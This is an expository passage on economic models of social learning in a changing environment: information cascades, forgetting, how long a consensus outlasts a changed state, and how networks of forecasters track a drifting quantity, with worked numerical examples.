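In the 1992 example, making past signals public would have removed nearly all the excess changes in action. Huang makes the same comparison for a state that keeps changing, and finds that the answer depends on how accurate the signals are.

When signals are public, a diner may still choose A despite a signal for B, but later diners see that signal and take it into account. Diners therefore know more about the state, so a single misleading signal is less likely to make them switch. But the public belief also responds to every new signal, so it can cross one half at times when a cascade would have kept everyone making the same choice.

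The loss of cascades matters more when signals are weak and the state is stable. Huang proves that public signals lead to more switching when signals are weak enough (α close enough to one half) and the state changes rarely enough (ε no more than (2α − 1)²). In a simulation with α = 0.6 and ε = 0.01, diners who saw all past signals switched about 1.5 times as often as diners who saw only choices. At these values, a cascade can stop diners who see only choices from switching for up to 32 people. Diners who see all past signals have no such pause, and their evidence is often close to evenly balanced because each signal is weak.

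When signals are accurate, the result can go the other way. Suppose ε is a fixed fraction, between one half and one, of the error rate 1 − α. As α approaches 1, every cascade shrinks to a single imitator. Diners who see only choices soon return to following their own signals, and any misleading signal then makes them switch. Diners who see all the signals can usually recognise an isolated B among many As as an error.

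The inequalities in Huang's proof give bounds on the difference. With α = 0.99 and ε = 0.0075, the state changes in 0.75 per cent of periods. Diners who see the signals switch in at most 0.86 per cent of periods, while those who see only choices switch in at least 0.99 per cent. Huang hasn't found the exact boundary between the two regimes.

Choices hide much of what people know, but the weak-signal case shows that this can't be the only reason actions change more often than the state does. If public signals lead to even more switching, the excess must remain when nothing is hidden. Anyone who sees the state only through noisy evidence and picks whatever looks more likely will sometimes switch and then switch back while the state stays the same.

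### Remembering the choice but not the reason

A single person can be in the same position as the diners if she remembers what she did but not why. *An Economic Approach to the Psychology of Change* (Hirshleifer and Welch, 2002) compares a person or firm with this kind of amnesia to one that remembers everything. In a stable environment, memory loss makes the player more likely to continue an old policy, which the paper calls inertia. In a volatile environment, it can make the player less likely to continue it, which the paper calls impulsiveness.

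Staff turnover is one cause. *Institutional Memory, Inertia and Impulsiveness*, an earlier version of the work by Welch and Hirshleifer, describes a manager who can see what the firm did in the past but not why, because the people who decided have left. They find excess inertia if the firm had followed the policy for long enough before those people left. A policy followed only briefly carries little information, so a new manager has less reason to follow it.

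As Huang describes it, the 2002 paper uses a model with five periods and a single agent who keeps receiving signals. The restaurant model differs, but it can produce both effects if one diner returns every evening, cares only about that evening's meal and forgets her old signals. Her past choices then give her exactly the same information as the choices of a queue of strangers would.

In the first, stable case, α = 0.8, ε = 0.01, and her signals over four evenings are A, A, B, B. If she remembers every signal, the recent ones for B slightly outweigh the older ones for A, and she goes to B on the fourth evening. If she remembers only her choices, she goes to A on the third evening despite her signal, because two earlier visits to A are stronger evidence. By the fourth evening she has forgotten that signal. She remembers three visits to A and knows that the third is uninformative, but even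 with her new signal for B she puts A's chances at about 75 per cent, so she goes to A again.

Now let the state change much faster, with ε = 0.15, and suppose that her signals over five evenings are A, A, A, A, B. With full memory, she remembers all four A signals and puts A's chances at 52 per cent on the fifth evening, so she stays. Without it, the fourth visit carries no information, since after three visits to A she would have gone there whatever her signal was. The first three visits are also one period older by then, so a single B signal lowers her estimate of A's chances to 38 per cent, and she switches to B.

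In both cases she loses a signal, which would have given her reason to doubt her old policy in the stable case and confirmed it in the volatile case. Huang gives a similar intuition for the impulsive case. As the environment becomes more volatile, past actions become less relevant, until the forgetful agent always follows her latest signal, though an agent with full recall sometimes would not.

Hirshleifer and Welch infer that organisational routines should matter more in stable environments than in volatile ones. They also suggest that memory loss could explain some psychological biases. It may be sensible for a firm to keep a policy nobody can justify, because the policy may be its only record of what it once knew.

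### Swings of opinion as evidence of irrationality

In Huang's model, actions can change more often than the truth even when everyone reasons correctly, so frequent reversals don't necessarily mean that people are following fashion. She uses the choice of a university subject as an example. A subject's popularity could rise and fall several times while the demand for its graduates changes once, even though each student tries to match the current state and weighs the evidence correctly. The students get no reward for conforming and use no rule of thumb. In their survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues make the same point about cascades with a fixed state, which small shocks can upset although everyone is fully rational.

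So we can't tell good reasoning from bad from the fact that opinion changes more often than the truth. If opinion changed more often than private signals do, that would be harder to explain, since the theorem rules it out in the long run. Testing this requires a record of what each person privately knew, which field data rarely include. An experimenter who hands out the signals can compare the two rates directly.

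Bikhchandani and colleagues report that doctors removed children's tonsils more or less routinely for decades without controlled studies to support the practice. In the late 1960s and the 1970s, the operation was six times as frequent in New England as in Sweden. It later became less common. We can't tell from the operation rates alone whether doctors sensibly relied on their colleagues or copied them without thinking.

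Too little change is in one respect more informative than too much, because if actions switch less often than the state over a long period, at least one of the theorem's assumptions must be false. People might underestimate ε, or switching might take money or effort. But they needn't be irrational, because the theorem also assumes that the state is equally likely to switch in either direction. In the earlier example of a town where everybody ends up at A for good, actions stop changing while the state keeps changing, and each diner still makes the best choice she can.

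Another problem is that Huang counts a change whenever two successive people choose differently, which isn't what most people mean by a swing of opinion. Suppose 70 per cent of a town always prefers A, 30 per cent always prefers B, and they choose in random order. Successive choices then differ 42 per cent of the time, although nobody changes their mind. An opinion poll in the same town would find no movement. To compare a poll with the theorem, one would first have to work out how often the majority in the model changes sides and how many individual decisions go into each poll.

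## How long can a consensus outlast the facts behind it?

In the queue of diners, everyone sees every earlier choice in order, so a diner in the middle of a cascade can count how long it has lasted and work out how old its evidence is. A visitor to a real town sees only a few people eating and can't tell whether any of them has checked the alternatives lately. Levy and colleagues study the second situation. They find that the crowd can stay with an outdated choice for much of the time until the next change, and that larger samples or more accurate signals don't always help.

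### The model

The population is very large, and a new generation replaces it every period. Each newcomer sees a random sample of n choices from the previous period. She can then pay c for a private signal about the current state before picking A or B. She gets 1 if she picks the better restaurant and 0 if not, minus c if she bought the signal. She knows ε, but she doesn't know when the state last changed or which way the crowd has been moving.

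Suppose that, after seeing her sample, she believes A is better with probability p, where p is at least one half. If she goes to A without buying a signal, her expected payoff is p. If she buys a signal and follows it, she is right with probability α, so her expected payoff is α − c. She therefore gains nothing by buying a signal once p reaches p̂ = α − c. With α = 0.8 and c = 0.05, p̂ is 0.75.

### Why some people must keep checking

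In any steady state, at least some people use fresh evidence. If nobody bought signals, every choice would be copied from earlier choices, and any evidence behind the first one would concern a state that has since flipped many times. Samples would contain no information about the present, so every newcomer's belief would be one half. But a newcomer with that belief would buy a signal, because it would raise her payoff from 0.5 to 0.75.

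This argument holds only if a signal is worth its price to someone who knows nothing else or, when the two switching probabilities differ, to someone who knows only the base rate. The earlier town where everybody ended up at A for good doesn't meet this condition.

For the same reason, samples can't make every newcomer more than 75 per cent sure, because nobody would then buy a signal. Levy and colleagues compare this to a paradox in Grossman and Stiglitz's *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980). If a market reflected everything that traders know, no trader would have a reason to use her own information, so the market couldn't come to reflect it.

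### Seeing one earlier choice

Let n = 1, and let β be the share of people who buy a signal. If some people buy and others copy, both options must be equally good, so a newcomer must think the choice she sees is correct with probability exactly p̂.

The person she sees was in the same position one period earlier. If that person bought a signal, she was right with probability α, which equals p̂ + c. If she copied, she was right with probability p̂. On average, she was right with probability p̂ + βc. The state may have flipped since then, so the newcomer has to age this probability by one period:

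p̂ = (1 − 2ε)(p̂ + βc) + ε.

Solving for β gives

β = ε(2p̂ − 1) / [c(1 − 2ε)].

If a bought signal is right with probability α = 0.8 and costs c = 0.05, and the truth changes with probability ε = 0.01 each period, the share of people who buy is 0.01 × 0.5 / (0.05 × 0.98), or about 10 per cent. Choices are then right 75.5 per cent of the time. One period later, the truth may have changed, so those same choices are right only 75 per cent of the time. This equals the accuracy of a bought signal minus its cost, so the next generation is again indifferent between buying and copying.

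If the state changes less often, fewer people buy. The share is 1 per cent at ε = 0.001 and 56 per cent at ε = 0.05, and from ε = 0.083 upwards everybody buys. The payoff is 0.75 in all these cases, which is also what a diner would get if she had never seen anyone else's choice. The nine in ten who copy save the price of a signal, but they lose exactly as much in accuracy. (Biologists have found a similar equality between copiers and independent learners.)

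### Why two choices are enough when the state is fixed

A second sampled choice helps a great deal when the state never changes. Banerjee and Fudenberg (2004), in *Word-of-Mouth Learning*, showed that if people sample at least two earlier choices, everyone eventually chooses correctly. Signals were free in their model, but Levy, Peski and Vieille (2024), in *Supplement to "Stationary Social Learning in a Changing Environment"*, prove that the result also holds when signals cost something.

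In the example with α = 0.8 and c = 0.05, the first generation has nobody to watch, so everyone buys a signal and 80 per cent are right. In the second generation, people who see two identical choices copy them, and people who see one A and one B buy a signal. If a share z of one generation is right, the share in the next is

z² + 2z(1 − z)α.

The share rises from 80 per cent to 90, 95, 98 and 99 per cent over the next four generations and approaches 100 per cent. People with mixed samples supply new evidence that later benefits everyone else. If each person sampled only one choice, there would be no mixed samples, so the second generation would copy the first and the share would stay at 80 per cent forever.

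### Why two choices are not enough when the state changes

Suppose the state can flip, but people still copy whenever the two choices they see agree. If only a small share x is at B and the rest are at A, a newcomer sees one of each with a probability of about 2x, and then follows a signal. B's share is therefore multiplied by about 2(1 − α), or 0.4, in each period when A is better, and by about 2α, or 1.6, in each period when B is better.

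One period with A better and one with B better together multiply B's share by 0.64, so the two factors don't cancel. In general, the combined factor is 4α(1 − α), which is below 1 for any α between one half and 1. If A is better for a hundred periods, B's share shrinks by a factor of about 10⁴⁰. When B then becomes better, its share needs about 195 periods to recover, but B stays better for only a hundred periods on average. Eventually, one restaurant's share starts a decline from which it never recovers, and from then on everybody goes to the other one, regardless of which is better.

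Once that has happened, people's choices no longer reveal anything about which restaurant is better now. Someone who sees two diners at A should then think A has a one-half chance of being better, and buy a signal. So it can't be optimal for everyone with a unanimous sample to copy it. Levy and colleagues conclude that in any equilibrium, a newcomer who sees two diners at the same restaurant is no more than p̂ sure that it is the better one, however rarely the state changes.

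When all signals have the same accuracy α, the payoff is therefore α − c whether people see two earlier choices, one or none. If c = 0 and α = 0.8, people are right 80 per cent of the time. The diners in the earlier queue had the same kind of signal but were right about 85 per cent of the time when ε = 0.01, because they could work out when the evidence behind a cascade had become too old. A newcomer who sees a random sample of choices can't do this.

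### When seeing two choices is worse than seeing one

If signals vary in strength, two sampled choices can even be worse than one. Suppose half of all signals are 90 per cent accurate, the other half are 70 per cent accurate, and a buyer learns which kind she has. Signals still cost 0.05. Someone with no other information gets an average of 0.75 from buying, after the cost. Someone with a belief of 0.8 can ignore a weak signal and follow a strong one, so she is right with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.85. After paying for the signal she gets 0.8, the same as without buying, so p̂ is 0.8.

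When people sample one choice, everyone gets 0.8 as long as ε is below about 0.07. When they sample two, those who see two matching choices get at most 0.8, and those who see one of each are back at even odds and get 0.75, so the average is below 0.8.

The loss is small if the state rarely changes, because mixed samples are then rare. Suppose a newcomer copies just one of the choices she sees. The person she copies did as well as the average person, and the state has flipped since with probability ε, so her expected payoff is at most ε below the average. Looking at a second choice can therefore add at most ε. But if the two choices differ, she knows to buy a signal, which raises her payoff from 0.5 to 0.75. Mixed samples can therefore occur at most ε / 0.25 of the time, or 4 per cent when ε = 0.01. Each one lowers the payoff by 0.05 compared with the case of a single sampled choice, so the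 average loss is at most 0.002.

### Inertia followed by a rapid swing

The same argument applies to any sample of two or more, so when changes are rare, nearly everyone makes the same choice nearly all the time. But the consensus can't be permanent, because nobody would want to copy a permanent consensus. Some people with unanimous samples must therefore buy signals, just often enough to maintain a little dissent.

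The share of people with a unanimous sample who buy can be extremely small. In the equilibria that Levy and colleagues construct, it falls faster than any power of ε as changes become rarer. For n = 2 with α = 0.8, c = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, a rough calculation gives a share near one in a billion. If the share were much larger, the crowd would react to changes so quickly that it would be right more than 75 per cent of the time, and nobody in this group would buy.

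Suppose everyone has long chosen A when B becomes better and stays better. If one in a billion people with unanimous samples is a buyer, B's share grows as follows.

| Periods since the change | Share of people at B |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.00002% |
| 20 | 0.002% |
| 30 | 0.2% |
| 35 | 2% |
| 40 | 21% |
| 43 | 59% |
| 45 | 85% |
| 50 | 99.8% |

For thirty periods, an observer would see almost no change, although B's share is growing by about 60 per cent per period. Most newcomers see two people at A and copy them. Once B's share reaches a few per cent, it becomes common to see one person at A and one at B, many people buy signals, and the crowd switches to B within about ten periods. Levy and colleagues write that the popularity of the new choice snowballs once the phase of inertia ends.

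The shift from mechanical to quartz watches in the 1970s and Facebook's overtaking of MySpace have been offered as examples of one consensus replacing another. They only illustrate the pattern, because a rapid swing could also happen when users of a network want to be where their friends are, a motive the model leaves out.

B may not stay better long enough for the crowd to move. The chance that it stays better for 42 periods is 0.99^42, or about 66 per cent. Otherwise, the state usually flips back before most people notice, and the old consensus is right again by luck. Overall, the crowd is at the wrong restaurant about a quarter of the time. In their 2022 draft, Levy and colleagues put this share at 1 − p̂ in the limit of rare changes, when people with unanimous samples are indifferent about buying.

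A consensus therefore outlasts the facts by an average of (1 − p̂)/ε periods per change. In the example, that is about 25 periods if the state changes every hundred periods and 250 if it changes every thousand. When the state changes less often, people have more time to adjust but also check less often, and the share of time they spend on the wrong choice stays the same.

Such a tiny share of buyers makes sense only in a very large population. In a town of a thousand, a share of one in a billion would mean that nobody buys, and dissent would die out between changes. People there would have to check more often for the crowd to respond at all, so the figures in the table would change. The delay would still occur for the same reason, because people wouldn't pay to check a consensus they had good reason to trust.

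### How more accurate signals can make people worse off

Larger samples make dissent easier to see. When only a small share x disagrees with the consensus, a newcomer who samples n choices sees a dissenter with probability of about nx. If she then buys a signal, the dissenting share is multiplied each period by nα when the dissenters are right and by n(1 − α) when they are wrong. If the product of these two factors, n²α(1 − α), is below 1, copying unanimous samples traps the population, as it did with n = 2.

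More accurate signals make this product smaller. The trap exists for α above 0.873 when n = 3, above 0.958 when n = 5 and above 0.990 when n = 10. Levy and colleagues conclude that learning is incomplete when signals are accurate enough, even if people take large samples. If the signal cost c is also low, there is an equilibrium in which the payoff is only α − c, the same as with no sample. Their theorem doesn't rule out other equilibria with a different payoff.

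When signals are less accurate, copying unanimous samples doesn't trap the population, and social learning can have some value. Suppose n = 3, α = 0.7, and people copy unanimous samples and buy a signal otherwise. While nearly everyone is at A, B's small share is multiplied each period by 2.1 if B is better and by 0.9 if A is better, so one period of growth offsets about seven of decline. Growth and decline must balance in the long run, so B is better in only about one in eight of the periods when nearly everyone is at A, and the consensus is right about 88 per cent of the time.

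With α = 0.8, the factors are 2.4 and 0.6. The better signals make justified dissent grow only slightly faster, but they make mistaken dissent die out much faster. One period of growth now offsets less than two periods of decline, so if everyone copied the consensus, it would be right only 63 per cent of the time. People with unanimous samples would then rather buy signals than copy. Some do, which makes the consensus right just often enough that they are indifferent between the two.

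The next table gives the highest equilibrium payoff for n = 3 and c = 0.01 when changes are very rare. The values follow from formulas in the supplement by Levy and colleagues.

| Signal accuracy α | Payoff without seeing others | Payoff with three sampled choices |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

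People whose signals are right 70 per cent of the time do better than people whose signals are right 80 per cent of the time. Occasional wrong signals keep a few people at the restaurant that is currently worse, so the crowd can find it quickly when it becomes the better one. Dasaratha and colleagues also find that diversity helps learning, although in their networks the diversity comes from people having signals of different precision.

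Levy and colleagues infer that more accurate signals do harm as long as they don't lead people to buy more of them. But above an accuracy of 0.76, the payoff in the table rises again, though only as fast as it would for someone who watched nobody.

Very accurate signals can also make the minority in a mixed sample more likely to be right than the majority. Suppose α = 0.99, and a newcomer sees two people at A and one at B. She should put the chance that B is better at about 58 per cent. When A is better, the last people at B disappear almost at once, so she would rarely see one. A crowd leaving A for B takes longer to move, so most samples with a single B come from such periods. If signals are accurate but expensive, the numerical results include equilibria in which people with mixed samples sometimes follow the minority without buying a signal. This preserves more dissent and helps the crowd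 respond to changes.

### Why older samples can help

So far, people have sampled choices only from the previous period. In their 2022 draft, Levy and colleagues also let people see older choices, without knowing when each choice was made. Each sampled choice comes from the last period with probability ρ, from the one before with probability ρ(1 − ρ), and so on. The same probabilities apply in a town where a share ρ of the residents is replaced each period and the others keep their old choices.

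When people sample only one choice, older information is never better. If ρ is one half and ε = 0.01, the chance that the current state differs from the state when the sampled choice was made rises from 1 per cent to about 2 per cent. In the first example, this doubles the share of people who buy signals to about 20 per cent, while the payoff stays at 0.75.

With larger samples, including older choices can raise the payoff. Choices from different periods are less likely to agree, so old dissent remains visible for longer. One example has n = 3, α = 0.75 and c = 0.01, with very rare changes. If all sampled choices are recent, dissent is multiplied by 2.25 when it is right and by 0.75 when it is wrong. A consensus that everyone copied would be right only 73.8 per cent of the time, slightly less than p̂, so the payoff is 0.74. With ρ = ½, the factors become 1.625 and 0.875, so dissent grows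 more slowly when it is right but disappears much more slowly when it is wrong. The same balance as before now makes the consensus right 78 per cent of the time, and the payoff rises to about 0.78.

### The exception: free signals without a limit on their strength

Levy and colleagues prove that the crowd keeps up with rare changes if signals are free and have no limit on their strength. The payoff then approaches 1 as ε approaches zero, for any sample size. As before, copying one sampled choice yields at most ε less than the average payoff, so using a signal as well can add at most ε. But if signals can be arbitrarily strong, a free signal always has some value to a person who isn't certain, because it might be strong enough to change her mind. Its value can fall to almost nothing only if she is almost certain already. So when changes are very rare, the choices she sees must be almost perfectly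 reliable.

Both conditions matter. If signals have limited strength, a sufficiently confident person ignores them even when they are free. If getting them takes any money or effort, she stops once she is nearly certain, however strong they might turn out to be. Checking usually takes some time or attention, so the exception is probably narrow.

Letting people report numbers instead of picking A or B doesn't remove the problem either. With a fixed state, such reports can pool people's information almost perfectly, as in Banerjee's example of guesses. Levy and colleagues give an example with a changing state, in which people report how likely A is to be better, are penalised by the square of their error, and can buy a perfect signal. If the signal costs 0.09, it is worth buying only for someone who is at most 90 per cent sure which option is better. In their equilibrium, everyone buys the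 signal in the same period and learns the state. When ε = 0.01, their confidence then declines for about eleven periods until everyone buys again. Between purchases, each report is last period's report moved slightly towards 50 per cent to allow for a possible change, so nobody notices if the state has changed.

### What a planner could achieve

When the truth rarely changes, these losses come from people's incentives rather than from the changes themselves. Levy and colleagues show this by considering a planner who faces the same signals, costs and samples but can tell people what to do. As changes become rare, she can bring the payoff arbitrarily close to 1.

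Her scheme requires very little checking. People with a unanimous sample buy a signal with probability about ε, and this probability rises steadily to 1 as samples approach an even split. Inertia after a change then lasts for a time proportional to log(1/ε), which is very short compared with the 1/ε periods that a state lasts. In the 2022 draft, the shortfall from a perfect payoff is at most proportional to ε(1 + log(1/ε)).

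In the earlier example, with n = 2, α = 0.8, c = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, if one in a hundred people with unanimous samples buys a signal and follows it, most of the crowd has switched by the ninth period after a change, instead of the forty-third. The average payoff is about 0.93, compared with 0.75 in equilibrium. But nobody with a unanimous sample would choose to buy a signal, because she would be right more than 90 per cent of the time if she copied, and checking gives her a payoff of only 0.75. The benefit of her check goes to people who arrive later, as with the herd externality in Banerjee's restaurant example.

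### Do people rely too much on private evidence?

The planner's scheme suggests that people rely too little on private evidence, but this may not always be true. In *A Welfare Analysis of a Steady-State Model of Observational Learning*, Kabos and Meyer (2021) ask whether people give their private information more or less weight than a planner would want. The state in their model also keeps changing, but the record of past actions can contain errors.

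In the model of Levy and colleagues with n = 1, α = 0.8, c = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, 10 per cent of people buy signals in equilibrium, but the average payoff is highest when about 33 per cent do. A planner who chose that share would raise the average payoff from 0.75 to 0.77. When all signals have the same accuracy, the planner wants more people to buy than do in equilibrium whenever some people copy.

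Recording errors make this gap smaller. For someone who sees only one past choice, an error has the same effect as a change of state, because both make the record point to the wrong restaurant. If 5 per cent of choices are recorded wrongly, 67 per cent of people buy signals in equilibrium, while the planner would want 82 per cent to buy them. Her intervention would raise the payoff by only about 0.001, because copying is so unreliable that most people already check for themselves.

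With larger samples, it also matters who checks. In the equilibrium with accurate signals, people who see even one dissenter always check, while people with unanimous samples almost never do. Under the planner's scheme, people with unanimous samples check more often, and people who see a single dissenter in a large sample check less often. Levy and colleagues don't claim that this scheme is the best one for any given ε, so it doesn't prove that people with mixed samples check too much. But people with unanimous samples, who have the least reason to check, clearly check too little.

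## How well can a network follow a drifting quantity?

A diner's choice between two restaurants reveals at most one signal, and nothing during a cascade. Suppose instead that each grower announces a number, her best estimate of the current demand θ for a crop. Demand drifts by the rule given at the start, so next period's value is ρθ plus a random shock. Each period, every grower gets a free signal equal to θ plus her own error, and she wants her estimate to be as close to θ as possible.

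No grower has a reason to ignore her signal, and signals are free, so there are no cascades and no long waits for someone to check. Information still arrives late, because the estimates a grower sees are one period old and rest partly on even older estimates. Unless other values are given, the examples below use a variance of 1 for both shocks and signal errors, and ρ = 1. With ρ = 1, demand has no average to drift back to.

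### One person who remembers

Take a grower who never sees anyone else's estimates but remembers her own last one. When a new signal arrives, she moves part of the way towards it:

new estimate = old estimate + K × (new signal − old estimate).

If she chooses K to minimize her error, this rule is the Kalman filter, which the engineer Rudolf Kalman published in 1960. The best K depends on how accurate her old estimate is. If its error variance was v last period, its error variance as an estimate of today's demand is v + 1, because the shock since then adds 1. The signal's error variance is 1. The best weights are inversely proportional to these variances, so K = (v + 1)/(v + 2). Because the signal's error variance is 1, the new estimate's error variance is also (v + 1)/(v + 2).

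Her first signal leaves an error variance of 1. After the second it is 0.667, then 0.625, then 0.619, and it settles at 0.618, the solution of v² + v = 1. From then on she gives a weight of 0.62 to the current signal, 0.24 to the previous one and 0.09 to the one before that. How quickly she discounts old signals depends on how fast demand moves. If the shocks had a variance of only 0.01, K, the weight on the current signal, would be about 0.10 and old signals would count for much longer.

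She doesn't need to keep the old signals, because her last estimate, a single number, contains everything in them that still matters.

If she knew yesterday's demand exactly, her error variance would be 0.5. More information about the past cannot lower it further, because only today's signal reflects today's shock. Other growers can therefore reduce her error variance from 0.618 to 0.5 at best.

### Models in which people average

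The standard model of a network of such people goes back to DeGroot (1974). Each person repeatedly replaces her belief with a weighted average of her neighbours' beliefs, and the weights and the truth are both fixed. Frongillo, Schoenebeck and Tamuz (2011) extend this model to a quantity that takes a random walk. They credit Acemoglu, Nedic and Ozdaglar (2008) with a more general model, in which the sizes of the shocks and of the signal errors can vary over time. The 2008 paper's main result is that estimates converge if the shocks die out, so the paper mostly concerns a truth that eventually settles down.

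When the shocks have constant size, only the statistics of the errors converge. Frongillo and colleagues prove that if everyone uses fixed positive weights and gives some weight to their own new signal, the network reaches a steady state that doesn't depend on what people believed at the start. They also study a version in which people choose their weights each period to minimise their own errors. In a complete network, where everybody sees everybody, these weights settle quickly, always at the same values.

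In Shahrampour, Rakhlin and Jadbabaie (2013), a planner chooses the weights. *Learning from Neighbours about a Changing State* (Dasaratha, Golub and Hak, 2023) summarises that work as treating the network as a set of Kalman filters and bounding how well they perform. The bounds depend on ρ and on features of the network such as its spectral gap, which measures how fast information mixes and is small when communities have few links between them.

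In the final version of their model of a drifting state, published in 2023, Dasaratha and colleagues study large, incomplete networks in which everybody reasons correctly. A new person takes over each position in the network every period. She sees her neighbours' estimates from the last m periods, gets one signal and makes one estimate. Her best estimate is a weighted sum of what she sees, with more weight on accurate neighbours and less on those whose errors duplicate those of others. If C is the covariance matrix of the errors in everything she observes, the weights are the column sums of C⁻¹, scaled to add up to 1.

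The errors of a person's neighbours depend on the weights they use, which in turn depend on the errors of their own neighbours. An equilibrium is a set of weights that are all best responses to the errors they jointly produce. Dasaratha and colleagues prove that an equilibrium with constant weights always exists. So people who reason correctly behave much as DeGroot assumed, except that the environment determines their weights. Dasaratha and colleagues found no example with more than one equilibrium, but it is not known whether the equilibrium is always unique.

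### Why a very large crowd still lags

Suppose there are very many growers with equally good signals, and each sees everyone's estimates from the previous period but nothing older. Since these estimates are equally good, the best way for a grower to combine them is to average them. She then puts weight w on her own signal and 1 − w on this average, which we call the crowd's estimate.

When we average over everybody, the errors in the private signals cancel out, which leaves

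crowd's estimate today = w × today's θ + (1 − w) × crowd's estimate yesterday.

The shocks don't cancel, because they are the same for everybody. If the crowd's estimate has error variance c, then as a guide to the next period's demand it has error variance c + 1, and the formula gives

c = (1 − w)²(c + 1).

Each grower combines a signal of variance 1 with a crowd estimate of variance c + 1, so she chooses w = (c + 1)/(c + 2). Substituting this into the first equation gives c(c + 2)² = c + 1, whose only positive solution is c = 0.247. Then w and the error variance of each grower's own estimate are both 0.555.

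The crowd's estimate is 55 per cent today's demand, 25 per cent yesterday's, 11 per cent that of the day before, and so on. On average it is about 0.8 periods out of date. If demand has been rising by one unit per period for a long time, the crowd's estimate is 0.8 units too low, and adding another million growers doesn't change this. If θ were fixed, all these values would be equal and the crowd would be exactly right.

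An error variance of 0.555 instead of 0.5 is a small loss, but the loss grows when private signals are poor, because people then rely more on the crowd and the crowd's estimate becomes more out of date. With a signal error variance of 100, the same equations give each grower an error variance of 6.9, compared with 0.99 if she knew yesterday's demand. A lone grower with a memory would have 9.5, so a crowd of any size reduces her error variance by only about 30 per cent. Dasaratha and colleagues prove that the loss relative to knowing yesterday's demand has no upper limit as signals get worse and ρ approaches 1.

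### What selfish weights cost, and what one number is worth

The weight of 0.555 is best for each grower given what the others do, but it isn't best for the group. If every grower put a weight of 0.591 on her own signal, the crowd's estimate would contain less old information, and everyone's error variance would fall to 0.550. A grower who made this change alone would have an error variance of 0.558, so nobody has a reason to switch first. This is a milder form of the herd externality in Banerjee's restaurant example.

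Frongillo and colleagues showed this for two people and for very large groups, and conjectured that it holds for every size in between. Dasaratha and colleagues extend it to any network in which information can travel from each person to every other, provided that someone has at least two neighbours and all the equilibrium weights are positive. In such a network, a different set of weights would make everyone better off. They note that subjects in experiments with a fixed truth tend to give their own signals more weight than is best for them, and that doing so would help the group in this model.

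The gain from better weights is under one per cent, however. Letting each person carry a single number over to the next period helps much more. The number is her best estimate of the *previous* period's demand, made after seeing the others' estimates for that period. Frongillo and colleagues prove that in a complete network, this lets each person do as well as if she had seen all of everyone else's past signals.

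To see why, suppose all growers start the day with the same number R, their shared estimate of yesterday's demand. Each grower announces w × her signal + (1 − w) × R. The next day, anyone who remembers R can subtract (1 − w) × R from each announcement and divide by w to recover the signal. Each grower then averages all the signals and uses the Kalman filter to combine that average with R. The result is the next day's R, which is again the same for everyone.

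The table gives the error variance of each person's estimate in a complete network. The first and last rows follow from results in Frongillo and colleagues' paper, and the other rows follow from the same formulas.

| Number of people | Selfish weights | Best common weights | One remembered number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.586 | 0.585 | 0.577 |
| 10 | 0.561 | 0.557 | 0.522 |
| 100 | 0.556 | 0.551 | 0.502 |
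| Very many | 0.555 | 0.550 | 0.500 |

A hundred people who remember the number almost reach 0.5, but without it, going from ten people to infinitely many hardly helps. The floor of 0.555 is therefore a result about people with very short memories. It fits a stable group of forecasters less well than an organisation in which newcomers see what their colleagues currently think but not how those views came about. The proof also works only for a complete network, because R has to be the same for everyone. If people see different neighbours, they carry over different numbers, and nobody can subtract someone else's R exactly.

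### How two kinds of neighbours reveal the state

Newcomers with no memory can still do better than 0.555 if their neighbours' signals differ in precision. Dasaratha and colleagues call this variation signal diversity, the main idea of their paper.

Suppose half the growers, group A, have signals with error variance 1, and the other half, group B, have signals with error variance 2. Suppose for the moment that everyone knows the previous period's demand exactly. A member of group A has two guides to current demand, her signal and the previous value, and both have error variance 1. She gives each a weight of one half. A member of group B has a signal only half as precise, so she gives it a weight of one third. With very many growers, the signal errors average out, and the two groups' average estimates are

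A's average = ½ × current θ + ½ × previous θ,

B's average = ⅓ × current θ + ⅔ × previous θ.

A newcomer in the next period sees both averages. They are two equations with two unknowns, and she can solve them:

current θ = 4 × A's average − 3 × B's average.

If demand went from 100 to 106, group A's average is 103 and group B's is 102. Both are too low, but 4 × 103 − 3 × 102 gives the current demand, 106. Group B reacts more slowly to news than group A, so the gap between them shows how far and in which direction demand has just moved.

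The newcomer now knows the previous period's demand, as her predecessors did, so the assumption we started with holds for her too. Members of group A have an error variance of 0.5 and members of group B have one of 0.667, the lowest their signals allow. The growers don't need to know the previous value at the start. If they share only a rough guess of it, the guess replaces "previous θ" in both equations, and the newcomer can still eliminate it as long as she knows the weights.

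The weight of −3 on group B is an example of anti-imitation, where someone moves her estimate away from what certain people report. Group B's estimates are useful to the newcomer because they contain more of the old information that she wants to remove.

If all signals are equally good, this method defeats itself, much as in the market that Grossman and Stiglitz described. If everyone knew yesterday's demand, everyone would give it the same weight, so all estimates would mix old and new in the same proportions and nobody could separate them. A planner could get round this by telling half of a very large group to put a weight of 0.55 on their own signals and the other half to put 0.45. Newcomers could then recover yesterday's demand by giving the two halves' average estimates weights of 5.5 and −4.5, and everybody's error variance would be 0.505. But self-interested growers wouldn't follow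 these instructions, because a grower who knows yesterday's demand does best with a weight of 0.5. Frongillo and colleagues prove that no fixed, nonnegative weights can bring a large group to the 0.5 benchmark, but the planner's scheme doesn't contradict them because it uses a negative weight.

Making one person's signal worse can have the same effect as the planner's instructions. Suppose that one grower in the earlier example, where signals have an error variance of 100, loses her signal altogether. She can then only repeat the crowd's estimate, so the next generation knows exactly what to subtract from everyone else's. In a large enough group, the error variance of the others' estimates falls from 6.9 to 0.99, and even hers falls to 1. Dasaratha and colleagues use this case to show that less information for one person can benefit everyone. With good signals, only she would lose. If signals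 had an error variance of 1, the error variance of her estimate would rise from 0.555 to 1, while the others' would fall to 0.5.

### How many neighbours, and how different?

Large weights of opposite sign also magnify any signal errors that haven't averaged out. With n people in each group, 4A − 3B estimates last period's demand with an error variance of about 6/n. With a hundred people per group, this is 0.06, much better than the 0.247 for the crowd with identical signals. With ten, it is 0.6, and a newcomer would do better with less extreme weights.

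The more alike the groups are, the more neighbours she needs. If the error variances are 1 and 1.1 instead of 1 and 2, the weights that cancel the old information are 22 and −21, and the error variance is 231/n, so she needs almost forty times as many neighbours for the same accuracy.

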